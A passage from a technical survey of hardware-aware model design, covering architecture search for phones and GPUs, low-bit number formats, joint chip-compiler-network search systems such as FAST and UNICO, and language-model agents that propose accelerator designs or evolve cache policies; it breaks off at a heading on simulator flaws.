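Liquid AI, a company that makes small models for phones and laptops, searched before the main training instead. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the team trained each candidate network on a reference dataset and scored it on more than 50 internal tests. They also compiled it for a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop processor, and measured the time to the first token, the time per later token and the peak memory use. They discarded candidates that exceeded a limit and kept the Pareto frontier of the rest.

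An earlier search at the company had used the model's error in predicting text as a proxy for quality and cache size as a proxy for efficiency. Neither reliably predicted benchmark scores or measured speed. The team found that replacing these proxies mattered much more than the choice of search algorithm.

The search repeatedly produced a simple design. In the version with 1.2 billion weights, 10 of the 16 layers mix each token with its close neighbours through a short convolution, and only 6 use attention. Adding linear attention or similar operators did not improve quality and usually made the model slower. Gu and colleagues got a different result, but they were optimising for long texts and large batches on an H100, while Liquid AI wanted fast answers for a single user on a phone.

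On a newer Samsung phone, this version generated 69.8 tokens a second after a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 67.5 for Google's Gemma 3 1B, 54.6 for Llama 3.2 1B and 39.7 for Qwen3-1.7B. After a 4,000-token prompt, Gemma 3 1B was faster, at 67.1 tokens a second compared with 55.5 for this version.

In all these projects, the software limited the search as much as the chip did. Nvidia's engineers had to modify their inference software before it could run Nemotron-51B, because the software only supported models with the same number of key-value heads in every attention layer. *MobileLLM-Flash* (2026) restricts its search to the types of attention its phone software already supports.

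### Number formats

Quantization means storing and computing a network's numbers with fewer bits. Most formats for neural networks are floating-point. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent e, and the rest hold a fraction f:

value = ± (1 + f) × 2^e

More exponent bits widen a number format's range, and more fraction bits bring neighbouring values closer together. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. The usual 8-bit format for weights, a version of FP8, has 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits. A 4-bit format with 2 exponent bits and 1 fraction bit can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

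The few values a four-bit number can take are useful only if they cover the right range, so block-scaled formats store one extra number, the scale, for each small block of values. In MXFP4, 32 four-bit numbers share an 8-bit scale, which is always a power of two, so each number takes (32 × 4 + 8) / 32 = 4.25 bits. Nvidia's NVFP4 stores a scale for every 16 numbers, or 4.5 bits per number, and its scale can also take values between the powers of two.

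Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.30. MXFP4 would use a scale of 1/16. Dividing by the scale turns 0.30 into 4.8, which rounds to 4 and is read back as 0.25. A weight of 0.10 comes back as 0.094, and a weight of 0.01 becomes zero. NVFP4 could choose a scale near 0.05 and reproduce 0.30 and 0.10 almost exactly. If the block also contained a weight of 3.0, the MXFP4 scale would rise to 1/2 and the 0.10 would become zero. Smaller blocks limit the number of weights that one outlier can distort.

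The table shows the size of a model with 70 billion weights, and how long the chip from the roofline example, with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, takes to read the weights once.

| Format | Bits per weight | Size | Time to read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 | 16 | 140 GB | 35 ms |
| FP8 | 8 | 70 GB | 17.5 ms |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 39 GB | 9.8 ms |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 37 GB | 9.3 ms |

When a chip decodes for a single user, its speed depends on how long it takes to read the weights from memory, so MXFP4 is nearly four times as fast as BF16. This holds even if the chip expands every weight to 16 bits before multiplying, as long as it expands them quickly, because its arithmetic units are mostly idle. Prefill is compute-bound, so it speeds up only if the chip can multiply the 4-bit numbers directly.

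### Choosing the bits for each layer

Some layers tolerate rounding better than others, so a network may lose less accuracy if the sensitive layers get more bits. *HAQ* (2018), from MIT, used reinforcement learning to choose between 1 and 8 bits for each layer. *Mixed-Precision Training and Compilation for RRAM-based Computing-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) sets out the loop:

1. The agent receives a description of each layer and picks its bit widths.
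2. The program checks the network against limits on latency, memory and power.
3. If the network exceeds a limit, the program lowers the bit widths layer by layer until it fits.
4. The quantized network trains for one pass through the data, and its accuracy becomes the reward.
5. A second network learns from the stored attempts to predict the reward, and its predictions guide the agent's next choices.

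Because of the third step, every attempt produces a usable network, whereas ConfuciuX's agent had to learn through penalties which designs were too large. The latency figures come from the target accelerator, not from operation counts.

*Design Automation for Efficient Deep Learning Computing* (2019) reports that these mixed networks were consistently more accurate than networks with 8 bits everywhere at the same latency. It also reports searches for three accelerators, in which the best choice of bits differed from one accelerator to another. The roofline model suggests that this is because the same layer may be memory-bound on one chip, where it gains from numbers with fewer bits, and compute-bound on another, where it gains from faster multiplications.

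Training a large language model for every attempt takes too much compute, so recent methods estimate once how sensitive each part is to lower precision, then divide up a fixed number of bits. *MixQuant* (2026) starts with every weight matrix at the lowest width and repeatedly makes the upgrade that has the best ratio of benefit to memory. If one more bit per weight takes 100 MB in matrix A and reduces the error by 0.02, but takes 20 MB in matrix B and reduces it by 0.01, *MixQuant* upgrades B first. *ScaleBITS* (2026) divides each matrix into blocks with their own widths. There are too many blocks to upgrade one at a time, so it upgrades the most sensitive ones in batches.

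These methods can improve accuracy at a given model size, but a smaller model does not necessarily run faster. *MixQuant* allows any width from 3 to 8 bits and simulates the rounding on 16-bit numbers, so it reports memory savings but no measured speed-up. For small models, the memory savings may not matter much either. *A Method for Layer Bit-Width Allocation in LLM Quantization via Performance Maximization* (2026) points out that a 2 GB model already fits easily on an 8 GB consumer GPU.

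### Formats need circuits

A chip can multiply only in the formats its circuits support. The H100 has FP8 circuits, and Bercovich and colleagues report that using them gives a speed-up of about 2x. The older A100 has no FP8 circuits, but *LLM-Inference-Bench* (2024) found that 8-bit integers helped on it. If a search assigns 5-bit numbers to a layer on a GPU that multiplies only 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, the layer takes less memory but its arithmetic is no faster than with 8 bits.

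Mixed bit widths can also slow down memory access, because GPUs read data most efficiently in regular blocks. In *SFMP*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify irregular memory layouts and computationally demanding searches as the two main weaknesses of earlier mixed-precision methods. Their method uses no search. It reorders the rows and columns of each matrix to group important weights together, gives each block a single width, and runs all the blocks with one kernel. They report better accuracy than layer-by-layer methods at equal memory, and faster inference.

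A number format can speed up a model considerably when the chip has circuits for it. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) stores the key-value cache of models such as DeepSeek-R1 in NVFP4 and computes attention directly on a GPU's 4-bit circuits. Attention ran 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast with 2,000 tokens in the cache and 2.2 to 2.8 times as fast with 128,000. The whole model's throughput was up to 2.3 times as high.

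Moderate quantization reduces accuracy so little that the loss is hard to measure. Storing the gpt-oss derivative's cache in FP8 instead of 16 bits lowered average accuracy at high effort from 59.4% to 58.7% and let the cache hold twice as many tokens. Calibrating the scales on sample data raised the average by half a point at high effort and lowered it by half a point at medium effort, so differences of this size may be noise.

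Released models mostly use a few number formats in a fixed pattern instead of a separate bit width for each layer. The 75-billion-weight Puzzle model comes in an FP8 version for the H100 generation and an NVFP4 version for the newer B200 generation. The FP8 version follows an existing recipe that quantizes the experts, some other large matrices and the cache. An extreme case is *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), which fits 74 billion weights into a 24 GB consumer GPU. That leaves less than 2.6 bits per weight, so the GPU must expand the weights before multiplying them. The team chose the storage format before the search and used it to calculate how many weights the network could have.

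## Searching hardware, compiler and network together

Most of the searches described so far change one or two parts of a design and keep the rest fixed. FAST, the Google system that Zhang and colleagues built, starts from one or more inference networks and searches over the chip's design, how each layer is mapped onto it, and which data the compiler keeps on it. Other systems change the network as well.

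### How FAST evaluates a design

A FAST chip is a grid of processing elements, each with a systolic array and a vector unit. The search sets the number of elements, the size of the arrays (1 to 256 units per side), the sizes of up to three levels of on-chip memory, the number of external memory channels and the batch size. The possible settings include designs similar to many existing chips. A few large arrays with shared memory resemble a TPU, while 1-by-1 arrays with private memories resemble Eyeriss.

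Each trial has four steps.

1. Google's Vizier service proposes a chip and limits the mappings to patterns that usually work, such as weight-stationary.
2. Timeloop looks for a good mapping of each convolution and matrix product. Its tiles must divide each dimension evenly, so FAST first pads awkward dimensions. If any layer has no valid mapping, FAST rejects the chip.
3. An integer program picks the tensors (the blocks of numbers that layers read and write) that will stay in on-chip memory.
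4. Formulas estimate the chip's speed, area and power, and Vizier uses the result to choose its next proposal.

The integer program starts from two running times for each layer, one with all its tensors on the chip and one with all of them in external memory. Keeping a tensor on the chip saves its transfer time, but no layer can run faster than it would with everything on the chip:

layer time = max(time with everything on chip, time with nothing on chip − transfer times of the tensors kept)

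Suppose a layer takes 4 microseconds with all its data on the chip and 10 with none of it there. Transferring its weights takes 5 microseconds, and transferring its inputs takes 3. Keeping the weights on the chip cuts the layer's time to 5 microseconds. Keeping the inputs there too saves only 1 more, because the layer can't take less than 4, so another layer may make better use of the space. The solver minimises the total time of all layers without exceeding the memory's capacity. Weights can stay on the chip from one request to the next, but then they take up space the whole time. An intermediate result can stay only if the next operation uses it.

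The 10²³⁰⁰ possible combinations are roughly the product of 10²⁰⁰⁰ mappings, 10³⁰⁰ storage choices and only 10¹³ chip designs. Zhang and colleagues ran 5,000 trials per experiment, with each trial taking between 10 minutes and 2 hours. A swarm-based optimiser found better chips than random search or Vizier's default Bayesian method, but only after about 2,000 trials.

They scored most designs by performance per watt of thermal design power (TDP), the rated power of a chip. They estimated TDP with formulas calibrated against production designs on a manufacturing process below 10 nanometres, assuming that every component was fully active at once. The baseline was a TPU v3 modelled as if made on the same process, so newer transistors do not explain the gains. The baseline's speed was also simulated. The simulator's speed estimates were on average within about 8% of a real TPU v3's and tended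 to be slightly too high.

### The chips that FAST found

Chips designed for a single network averaged 3.7 times the performance per TDP of the rescaled TPU v3. The gain reached 6.4 times for EfficientNet, but was 3.9 times for B7, the largest version, and 2.7 times for BERT with texts of 1,024 tokens. A single chip designed for a suite of five networks achieved 2.4 times, compared with an average of 2.8 times for chips specialised for each of those five. The 3.7 average is a less fair comparison because it includes more of the EfficientNets, which run especially badly on a TPU.

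EfficientNet runs badly on the TPU because its depthwise convolutions leave most of the chip's large arrays idle. A 3-by-3 filter fills at most 9 of the 128 positions along one side of a TPU array, but 9 of 32 on an array 32 units wide. The table compares the TPU v3 with two chips that the search found for EfficientNet-B7.

| | TPU v3 | FAST-Large | FAST-Small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systolic arrays | 4 of 128 × 128 | 64 of 32 × 32 | 8 of 64 × 32 |
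| Peak speed | 123 TFLOP/s | 131 TFLOP/s | 32 TFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 448 GB/s | 448 GB/s |
| Main on-chip memory | 32 MB | 128 MB | 8 MB |
| Share of peak speed reached | 14% | 61% | 74% |
| Images per second | 210 | 733 | 241 |
| Time per batch | 609 ms | 11 ms | 265 ms |
| Performance per TDP | 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

FAST-Large has as many multipliers as the TPU, but they are in smaller arrays, which need more data per second to stay busy. The chip has only half the TPU's memory bandwidth, but its large on-chip memory compensates by allowing fusion, which raises the network's arithmetic intensity from 63 to 383 operations per byte, well above the chip's ridge point of 292. FAST-Small uses no fusion. Its peak compute is so low that its ridge point is only 73, so its modest bandwidth is nearly enough.

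Zhang and colleagues also switched individual features of FAST-Large back to the TPU's version, one at a time. The table shows how much of its performance per TDP remained after each change.

| Change | EfficientNet-B7 | ResNet-50 | BERT, 1,024 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 MB of main on-chip memory | 53% | 75% | 51% |
| No FAST fusion | 45% | 59% | 44% |
| 128 × 128 arrays | 63% | 48% | 56% |
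| 32 KB local memories instead of 8 KB | 75% | 77% | 77% |

Without fusion, FAST-Large would be only 5% more efficient than the rescaled TPU on BERT. The extra on-chip memory doesn't make the chip faster without fusion, so most of the 128 MB would look wasteful in a search that left fusion out. This is a good reason to search the chip and the compiler together. However, the test exaggerates how much efficiency depends on fusion, since a search without fusion would have chosen a different chip. FAST-Small matches FAST-Large's efficiency on EfficientNet-B7 without using fusion. FAST-Large's advantage there is response time, since it can work in batches of 8 instead of 64 and so stay within the 15 ms limit of MLPerf, an industry benchmark.

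Software accounts for part of the gain. Using FAST's mappings and fusion on the TPU v3's hardware raised simulated throughput by a factor of 1.7, compared with 3.8 when the search could also design a chip for each network. The 1.7 figure may be too high, because some of the mappings might need hardware changes. The TPU v3 also has features for training across thousands of chips, which FAST's designs lack.

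### When a specialised chip pays for itself

A company has to recover the cost of developing a new chip through cheaper operation. Zhang and colleagues estimate the return as:

return = C × (1 − 1/S) / D

Here C is the lifetime cost of the old chips that the new ones would replace, S is the improvement in performance per dollar, and D is the development cost. A return of 1 means breaking even. For D, they assumed 65 engineer-years of work, about $26 million at their salary figures, plus manufacturing masks and licences.

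In this formula, the number of chips replaced matters more than how efficient the new ones are. Doubling performance per dollar saves half the old cost, so any further improvement can save at most the other half. Replacing 8,000 chips with ones that are 1.5 times as cost-effective therefore brings a higher return than replacing 2,000 with ones 100 times as cost-effective.

FAST's chips for single networks would break even at 2,164 to 3,534 units, and its chip for five networks at 2,792. The shared chip would probably be the better investment because it could replace far more of the old chips. These figures are rough because Google keeps its TPU costs secret. Zhang and colleagues instead used the list price of an Nvidia A100 server and assumed that performance per dollar improves as much as performance per TDP. A company would save less if its alternative were a newer, more efficient chip.

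### Adding the network

FAST keeps the network fixed, so it cannot avoid the depthwise problem by changing the network. Zhou and colleagues' search can replace a depthwise convolution and the channel-mixing step before it with one ordinary convolution. The ordinary convolution takes more arithmetic but can run faster on an Edge TPU for some layer shapes, such as early layers with few channels.

Their chip template has seven parameters and 50,000 possible settings, while the simplest set of networks has 8.4 trillion members. For each trial, a reinforcement-learning policy picks a chip and a network together. A program trains the network for five passes through the data, and a cycle-accurate simulator estimates its latency on the chip. The score extends MnasNet's to include chip area:

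score = accuracy × (latency / target latency)^w × (area / target area)^v

In the strict version, each exponent is 0 if the design meets the target and −1 if it doesn't. A network with 77% accuracy that is 10% too slow would score 77 / 1.1 = 70. The search for smaller networks took about 5,000 trials.

Zhou and colleagues report about 1% higher accuracy than earlier networks at the same latency. At the same accuracy, they report about 20% lower latency on average and as little as half the energy use. The earlier networks ran on the default chip, so these figures combine the gains from a better network and a better chip. The next table shows the gain from changing the chip, measured by comparing the joint search with a search for networks on the default chip. All the chips had the same area limit.

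| Size of network | Default chip | Joint search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 74.6%, 0.38 ms, 0.82 mJ | 74.9%, 0.30 ms, 0.75 mJ |
| Medium | 75.3%, 0.52 ms, 1.32 mJ | 77.9%, 0.51 ms, 1.12 mJ |
| Large | 78.2%, 0.74 ms, 1.75 mJ | 79.5%, 0.72 ms, 1.46 mJ |

Energy fell by 9% to 17%, and accuracy rose too, so the saving at equal accuracy would be larger. But the medium result probably overstates the benefit of joint search, because a version of EfficientNet-B1 reached 76.9% accuracy in 0.51 ms on the default chip, which suggests that the search on that chip had missed better networks.

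A joint search also differs from searching for the chip and the network in turn. In the 2021 experiment described earlier, Zhou and colleagues chose a chip for a fixed network and then a network for that chip. In *Towards the Co-Design of Neural Networks and Accelerators*, Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2022) tried the opposite order. They started with a chip, searched for networks that suited it, and then adjusted the chip to the best few networks as a group to avoid overfitting to one of them. With the same number of trials, this also did much worse than the joint search, and giving it twice as many trials narrowed the gap but did not close it.

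The chips from the joint search suggest why. Networks with the ordinary convolutions got chips with larger local memories and register files, while small networks with tight latency limits got chips with more processing elements and less memory. On a chip with little memory, the ordinary convolutions perform worse than they could, so a search for networks may reject them. There is then no reason to add memory in a later search for chips.

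Zhou and colleagues also ran their image-segmentation networks on two existing chips, Google's Coral and the Edge TPU in the Pixel 6 phone. On Coral, their network was 27% faster than one based on EfficientNet and 1% more accurate. On the Pixel 6, their networks were 3% more accurate than hand-optimised ones at the same latency. These measurements support the networks and the simulator but don't test the new chip designs, which exist only in simulation.

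### One search loop or two

A search over chips and mappings can run as two nested loops, where the outer loop proposes a chip and the inner loop looks for the best mapping on it. FAST largely works this way. Alternatively, a single loop can change both at once. Nested loops evaluate each chip with a good mapping but use many evaluations on bad chips. A single loop uses fewer evaluations per chip, but it may reject a good chip because it was paired with a poor mapping.

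*HASCO* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) nests a software search inside a hardware search. It first picks the basic operation that the hardware will provide, such as a small matrix product or a dot product, and works out the ways to build each layer from it. It then uses Bayesian optimisation to propose chip designs, and heuristics and reinforcement learning to find the software for each one. The resulting designs' latency was lower by a factor of 1.25 to 1.44 than that of hardware and software developed separately.

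To show why hardware and software should be searched together, Xiao and colleagues built two small accelerators on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. One had a 16-by-16 array and the other an 8-by-8 array. Two programs did the same amount of work on the chip and differed only in loop order. One was the fastest program on the large array, and the other was the fastest on the small one.

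*DiGamma* (2022), a successor to the genetic mapper GAMMA, searches the hardware and the mapping in a single loop. Each candidate's genes describe both the chip (its processing elements, memory levels and buffer sizes) and the mapping, and specialised operators change them while accounting for how the two interact. Its designs were 3 times as fast as those from the best general-purpose optimiser within the resources of an edge device, and 10 times as fast within those of a cloud chip. The better guide to what joint search contributes is the comparison with the best method that searched only the hardware or only the mapping, where DiGamma's designs were 1.25 times as fast within the edge limits and 2 times as fast within the cloud limits.

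*UNICO* (Rashidi, Gao and colleagues at Huawei, 2023) kept the nested loops but stopped the inner one early on weak chips. In a batch of 30, every chip gets a short mapping search. The 11 with the best results so far and 4 others whose results are improving fastest then get a longer one. Selecting chips only by their current results made the search do worse than HASCO, because it dropped promising chips before finding good mappings for them. The complete method did about 28% better than HASCO on a measure of the whole Pareto frontier. For edge devices, it took 7 to 31 hours per network, compared with 36 to 156 for HASCO on the same server.

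UNICO also searches for chips that will suit future networks. It favours chips whose latency and power barely change when the mapping is slightly worse than the best one, so that good performance does not depend on one mapping. Rashidi and colleagues tested this with three pairs of chips that did about equally well on three networks. On four other networks, the chip in each pair that was less sensitive to the mapping had 10% to 28.5% lower latency, though three pairs are not much evidence. In a larger test with eight unfamiliar networks, UNICO's chip beat HASCO's by 44% on a combined measure of latency, power and area, but part of that gain may come from UNICO's better search.

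The most realistic test used a simulator of a Huawei Ascend-like chip, and each evaluation took 2 to 10 minutes. UNICO's designs used 32% less power on average than the configuration Huawei's experts chose, and they cut latency by 12% and 26% on two of the networks.

Rashidi and colleagues compared UNICO with HASCO and two general-purpose methods but not with DiGamma, so it is still unclear whether one loop or two works better. The answer probably depends on what the inner loop has to evaluate. Formulas can evaluate a mapping in milliseconds, so nesting the loops is practical. But evaluating a network requires training it, so a complete network search for each of 100 chips would take hundreds of thousands of training runs. One solution is to train once and reuse the weights. Rashidi and colleagues describe NAAS, which takes its networks from Once-for-All and then uses evolutionary search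 to find a chip and mapping for them.

### Two systems from 2026

In *From LLM to Silicon*, Ganti and Xu (2026) use a single reinforcement-learning loop to choose a chip design and divide the work among its cores. Their company, XgenSilicon, designs chips as a mesh of small cores. The policy adjusts the size of the mesh, the design of the average core, and how the compiler splits operations among the cores. A separate step then fits each core's memory and vector width to its share of the work. For Llama 3.1 8B on a 3-nanometre process, the search chose 1,722 cores. The chip would hold all the weights in read-only memory and produce 29,809 tokens a second at 51 watts.

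| Search method | Tokens per second | Power | Combined score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random search | 8,421 | 38 W | 1.12 |
| Grid search | 14,230 | 42 W | 1.05 |
| Reinforcement learning | 29,809 | 51 W | 0.974 |

The learned policy's design had 3.5 times the throughput of random search's, but its score, which also counts power and area, was only 13% better. Each method was run once, for about 4,600 trials. The small number of trials probably favoured the learned policy. A full evaluation takes about 10 milliseconds, so random search could have tried a million designs in under three hours.

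All of these figures come from formulas. Ganti and Xu say the design needs validation in silicon before anyone makes competitive claims for it, and they attribute most of its advantage over GPUs to storing weights on the chip. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the mesh, which is 41 by 42 cores in the results and 46 by 46 in some charts.

*A3C3* (Yildirim, Huang and Chen, 2026) combines several earlier systems into a general method. Its basic unit is the bundle, a short sequence of layers together with a hardware design that runs it, including tile sizes, parallelism and number formats. The method measures each bundle on the target device and discards the poor ones. It then searches for a network and an accelerator built from the remaining bundles, and generates the trained model and the hardware code. Because every bundle includes a working hardware design, the accelerator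 can always run the network that the search finds.

SkyNet, one of these systems, detects objects from drones. Nearly a third of its targets cover less than 1% of the image, so shrinking the image too early would lose them. The search set the number of channels in each layer and where to shrink the image, and produced a network with 13 convolutional layers and only about 400,000 weights. Another system, EDD, turns the choices of layer, number format and hardware settings into continuous variables and adjusts them all by gradient descent. For language models, Yildirim and colleagues include methods that speed up decoding or compress the key-value cache on existing GPUs. This is a looser kind of co-design because the hardware stays the same.

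SkyNet's designers measured their bundles on an Nvidia embedded GPU and an FPGA. A team can load a new accelerator onto an FPGA and time it without manufacturing a chip, although it runs slower and uses more energy than it would as a custom chip. None of the groups behind these systems reports manufacturing a custom chip from a design its search produced.

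## Language models that propose and revise architectures

Most of the search methods so far reduce each simulation to a score. A simulator can also report how long each operation took and what it was waiting for, and a language model can use that information to work out what to change in the design. Some researchers have a language model pick the next values for a fixed list of chip parameters, while others have it write new hardware mechanisms as code.

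### Picking the next parameters

CriticNPU, built by He and colleagues, pairs a language model with a roofline. It designs separate chips for prefill and decode. The language model proposes the number and size of the arrays, the clock rate, the scratchpad size and a few other parameters. Before simulating a proposal, the program predicts its speed from the results of a chip it has already simulated:

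- compute-bound operations: new time = old time × old peak compute / new peak compute
- memory-bound operations: new time = old time × old bandwidth / new bandwidth

Suppose the simulated chip has 8 arrays at 1 GHz, and prefill takes 6 ms in compute-bound operations and 3 ms in memory-bound ones. The language model proposes 12 arrays of the same size at 0.9 GHz, with the same memory bandwidth. The compute-bound part should take 6 × (8 × 1.0) / (12 × 0.9) = 4.4 ms, for a total of 7.4 ms. The program simulates the proposal if the best chip so far takes 8 ms, but skips it if the best takes 7 ms.

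The rule uses the old chip's ridge point to classify operations as compute-bound. The new chip's ridge point is 35% higher, so an operation just above the old one would become memory-bound and gain less than the rule predicts. Real operations also fall short of the chip's peak rates, so the program uses each simulation to estimate the share of peak that each type of operation reaches. In one prefill test, the feed-forward products reached 54% of peak compute and attention reached 15%.

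After each simulation, the program reports to the language model what share of the time is compute-bound or memory-bound and how particular changes would affect latency. Formulas produce all these numbers, and the language model only reads them.

He and colleagues tested the method on six language models in 16 deployment settings each, for a total of 96 cases per phase. Their baselines included LLM-DSE and Google's LLM-Box, which also use language models. LLM-DSE was built to tune the settings of tools that compile programs into circuits, and LLM-Box to map language models onto existing accelerators. Neither was designed to choose chip parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they perform their intended tasks.

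| Method | Best or tied, prefill | Best or tied, decode | Simulations per run | Median simulations to get within 2% of the best prefill design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CriticNPU | 74% | 87.5% | 54 | 14 |
| Greedy search | 79% | 98% | 130 | 30 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 53% | 99% | 117 | 22 |
| LLM-DSE | 49% | 85% | 106 | 47 |
| LLM-Box | 26% | 75% | 112 | 55 |

Greedy search won more often than CriticNPU in both phases, but it used 2.4 times as many simulations. The top three methods all came within about 1% of the best latency on average, so CriticNPU's main advantage is that it needs fewer simulations. That advantage mostly disappears for decode, where CriticNPU and Bayesian optimisation both needed a median of 8 simulations to get within 2% of the best design. The group used an analytical simulator. Running fewer simulations would matter more with a slow, detailed simulator,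 but the group did not test this.

*LUMINA*, by Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, uses a language model to search 4.7 million GPU designs. The model first reads the simulator's code to find out which parameters affect which results, then runs small experiments to measure the effects. In each round, the simulator reports the main cause of delay. The model then enlarges the resource responsible and shrinks the least critical one to save area.

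With the detailed simulator, 20 evaluations took about a week. Six of the designs had lower prefill latency, lower decode latency and less area than a simulated Nvidia A100. The black-box methods found no such designs in 20 evaluations. The smaller of the two designs Zhang and colleagues describe has 64 cores instead of the A100's 108, but its arrays are 32 by 32 instead of 16 by 16, so it has 2.4 times as many multipliers. It also has twice as many links to other chips and one more memory channel. It takes up 77% of the A100's area, and its prefill time is 28% lower.

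Its decode time is only 5% lower, which is within the simulator's stated error of up to 10%. The search also optimised for a single workload, GPT-3 with fixed text lengths, whereas the A100 must run many kinds of program.

The paper's headline figure, 17.5 times the efficiency of other methods, comes from a separate test with 1,000 evaluations per method on a simple roofline model. In that test, LUMINA found 421 designs that beat the A100, compared with 24 for ant-colony optimisation. Many of the 421 may be small variations on one another. LUMINA led by 32.9% on a measure of the whole Pareto frontier.

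*Beacon* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) designs accelerators made of several smaller dies, or chiplets, that can differ from one another. One agent finds the layers that matter most, a second diagnoses what is causing delay, and a third proposes a change. Each evaluation takes tens of minutes.

In a small example with 324 possible designs, a language model given detailed reports found the best design in 5 evaluations, while Bayesian optimisation, using only the score, needed 86. Bayesian optimisation tried a chiplet with many multipliers and a 2 MB buffer, which scored badly. The score did not show whether the multipliers or the buffer were at fault, so the search stayed with smaller chiplets for a long time. The first report given to the language model identified the bottleneck operation, and the model then chose many multipliers together with an 8 MB buffer.

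In larger tests, Beacon's designs scored 25.1% to 93.5% better than those from random search, Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning with the same number of evaluations. The score is the product of latency, energy and cost, so a 25% improvement amounts to about 9% on each if spread evenly. The comparison may also favour Beacon, because its agent can set several parameters to any allowed value at once, while random search and reinforcement learning make one change at a time, usually to a neighbouring value. With only tens of evaluations, those two methods can't get far from their starting designs.

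### Writing new mechanisms

All of these systems choose from options that people have listed. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *ArchAgent*, instead let language models write the logic of a hardware component. (An unrelated system for designing whole clusters has the same name.) ArchAgent is built on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has also improved a TPU circuit. AlphaEvolve combines language models with evolutionary search:

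1. People supply a task description, a program to start from and a way to score new versions.
2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt with their results.
3. A language model writes a changed version. ArchAgent used two Gemini 2.5 models, one fast and one better at reasoning.
4. The evaluator compiles the new program and scores it. In ArchAgent, it runs the program in ChampSim, a public processor simulator, and measures how many instructions the processor completes per clock cycle.
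5. The program and its score go into the database, and the next round begins. The database keeps varied designs as well as the best ones, so that the search does not settle on one idea too early.

The component was a cache replacement policy for ordinary processors. When a cache is full, the policy decides which block of data to remove. Scratchpads in AI accelerators have no such policy because software decides what they hold, so the results are evidence about the method and not about accelerators.

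On SPEC 2006, a standard set of processor benchmarks, ArchAgent started from Mockingjay, the best earlier cache replacement policy. After 18 days, it had a policy that made programs run 8.0% faster than they did under the rule of removing the least recently used block. Mockingjay's advantage over that rule was 7.0%, so the new policy gained about 0.9% over Mockingjay. Most of that gain came from adding a small counter of how often each block has been used and a rule that admits less new data when misses are frequent.

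The gain is small, but close to the 1.2% by which Mockingjay beat its predecessor. Gupta and colleagues estimate that ArchAgent worked three to five times as fast as the developers of earlier policies, though it could build on those developers' finished code.

ArchAgent took only two days to develop a policy for traces of Google's own multicore workloads. The workloads ran 8.2% faster with this policy than with the simple rule, compared with 2.9% faster with SHiP, the best older policy on these traces. The reported gain of 5.3% is the difference between these two figures. ArchAgent developed and tested the policy on the same 11 workloads, using longer stretches of them for the test, so the policy may do less well on others.

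*ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) evolved prefetchers, which guess what data a program will need and load it early, for three levels of cache. It tested them on workloads not used in the search. Changing all three prefetchers at once made little progress, so the system evolved them one at a time, freezing each before starting the next, and then adjusted them together. After two months, its prefetchers were 0.3% faster overall than the winning human design in a 2026 competition. They were about 2% faster with one core and limited memory bandwidth, but about 1.5% slower with several cores. Multicore simulations are so slow that the system used them only in the final stage.

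Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Architect*, used Claude Opus 5 and an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, and tried only 100 candidates in each run. Their prefetcher for the first level of cache was 4.9% faster on a single core, and 6.7% faster on four, than the best published one they tested. Their best replacement policy beat Mockingjay by 1.4% and 1.7% respectively, even though it started from the simple least-recently-used rule. They also evolved a branch predictor, which guesses which way a program will go next, to improve performance per watt. It kept 97.6% of the performance of TAGE-SC-L, a leading predictor, with about a tenth of the area, but the power saving was under 5%.

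### Reasoning or recall

A language model trained on the research literature might reproduce published designs without deriving them. Indirect evidence suggests that current systems mostly recombine known ideas.

ArchAgent's prompts included earlier policies, including SHiP, and its best policy for the Google traces was very close to SHiP. Unlike SHiP, it updates its predictions at every access instead of waiting until a block leaves the cache. Gonzalez and colleagues concede that the main parts of their prefetchers have "limited novelty" and describe language models as good at combining ideas. Kypriotis and colleagues also found mostly new combinations of established mechanisms. Their branch predictor moved away from its starting design and towards another published one. Such combinations can still be valuable because mechanisms compete for storage and bandwidth, and finding a set that works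 together takes many experiments.

Questions about made-up chips are a better test of reasoning because a model can't recall the answers from memory. Zhang and colleagues wrote 465 such multiple-choice questions for LUMINA. The best of three open-weight models identified the right response to a bottleneck 73% of the time, but chose the best new design only 40% of the time. The researchers then studied its mistakes and wrote rules to prevent them, such as always measuring changes from the same reference chip. With the rules, its scores rose to 80% and 63%. LUMINA also uses these rules, so its performance depends partly on human guidance.

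Language models are even weaker at predicting numbers. When He and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to predict the latency of new chips, its average error was 96%, compared with 47% for the roofline model. It was also worse at ranking the effects of proposed changes. ChatDSE, which uses a language model's estimates instead of a simulator, produced designs that were on average 3.5 times as slow as the best ones.

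The clearest test of what the language model adds would be to replace it with a simple program that gets the same bottleneck reports. He et al. removed other parts of CriticNPU but always kept a language model to propose designs. Without the roofline, the search found designs that were at most about 2% slower at prefill and equally fast at decode, but decode searches needed 38 to 48 simulations instead of 13 to 15. In another test, the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini found designs that were nearly as fast or faster, but it used 22% to 87% more simulations for prefill. A better language model seems to save some simulations, although they ran each combination only once.

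The baselines for LUMINA and Beacon are general-purpose methods that receive little more than scores, so comparisons with them can't separate the benefit of the language model from the benefit of the detailed reports it gets.

### Exploiting flaws in the simulator

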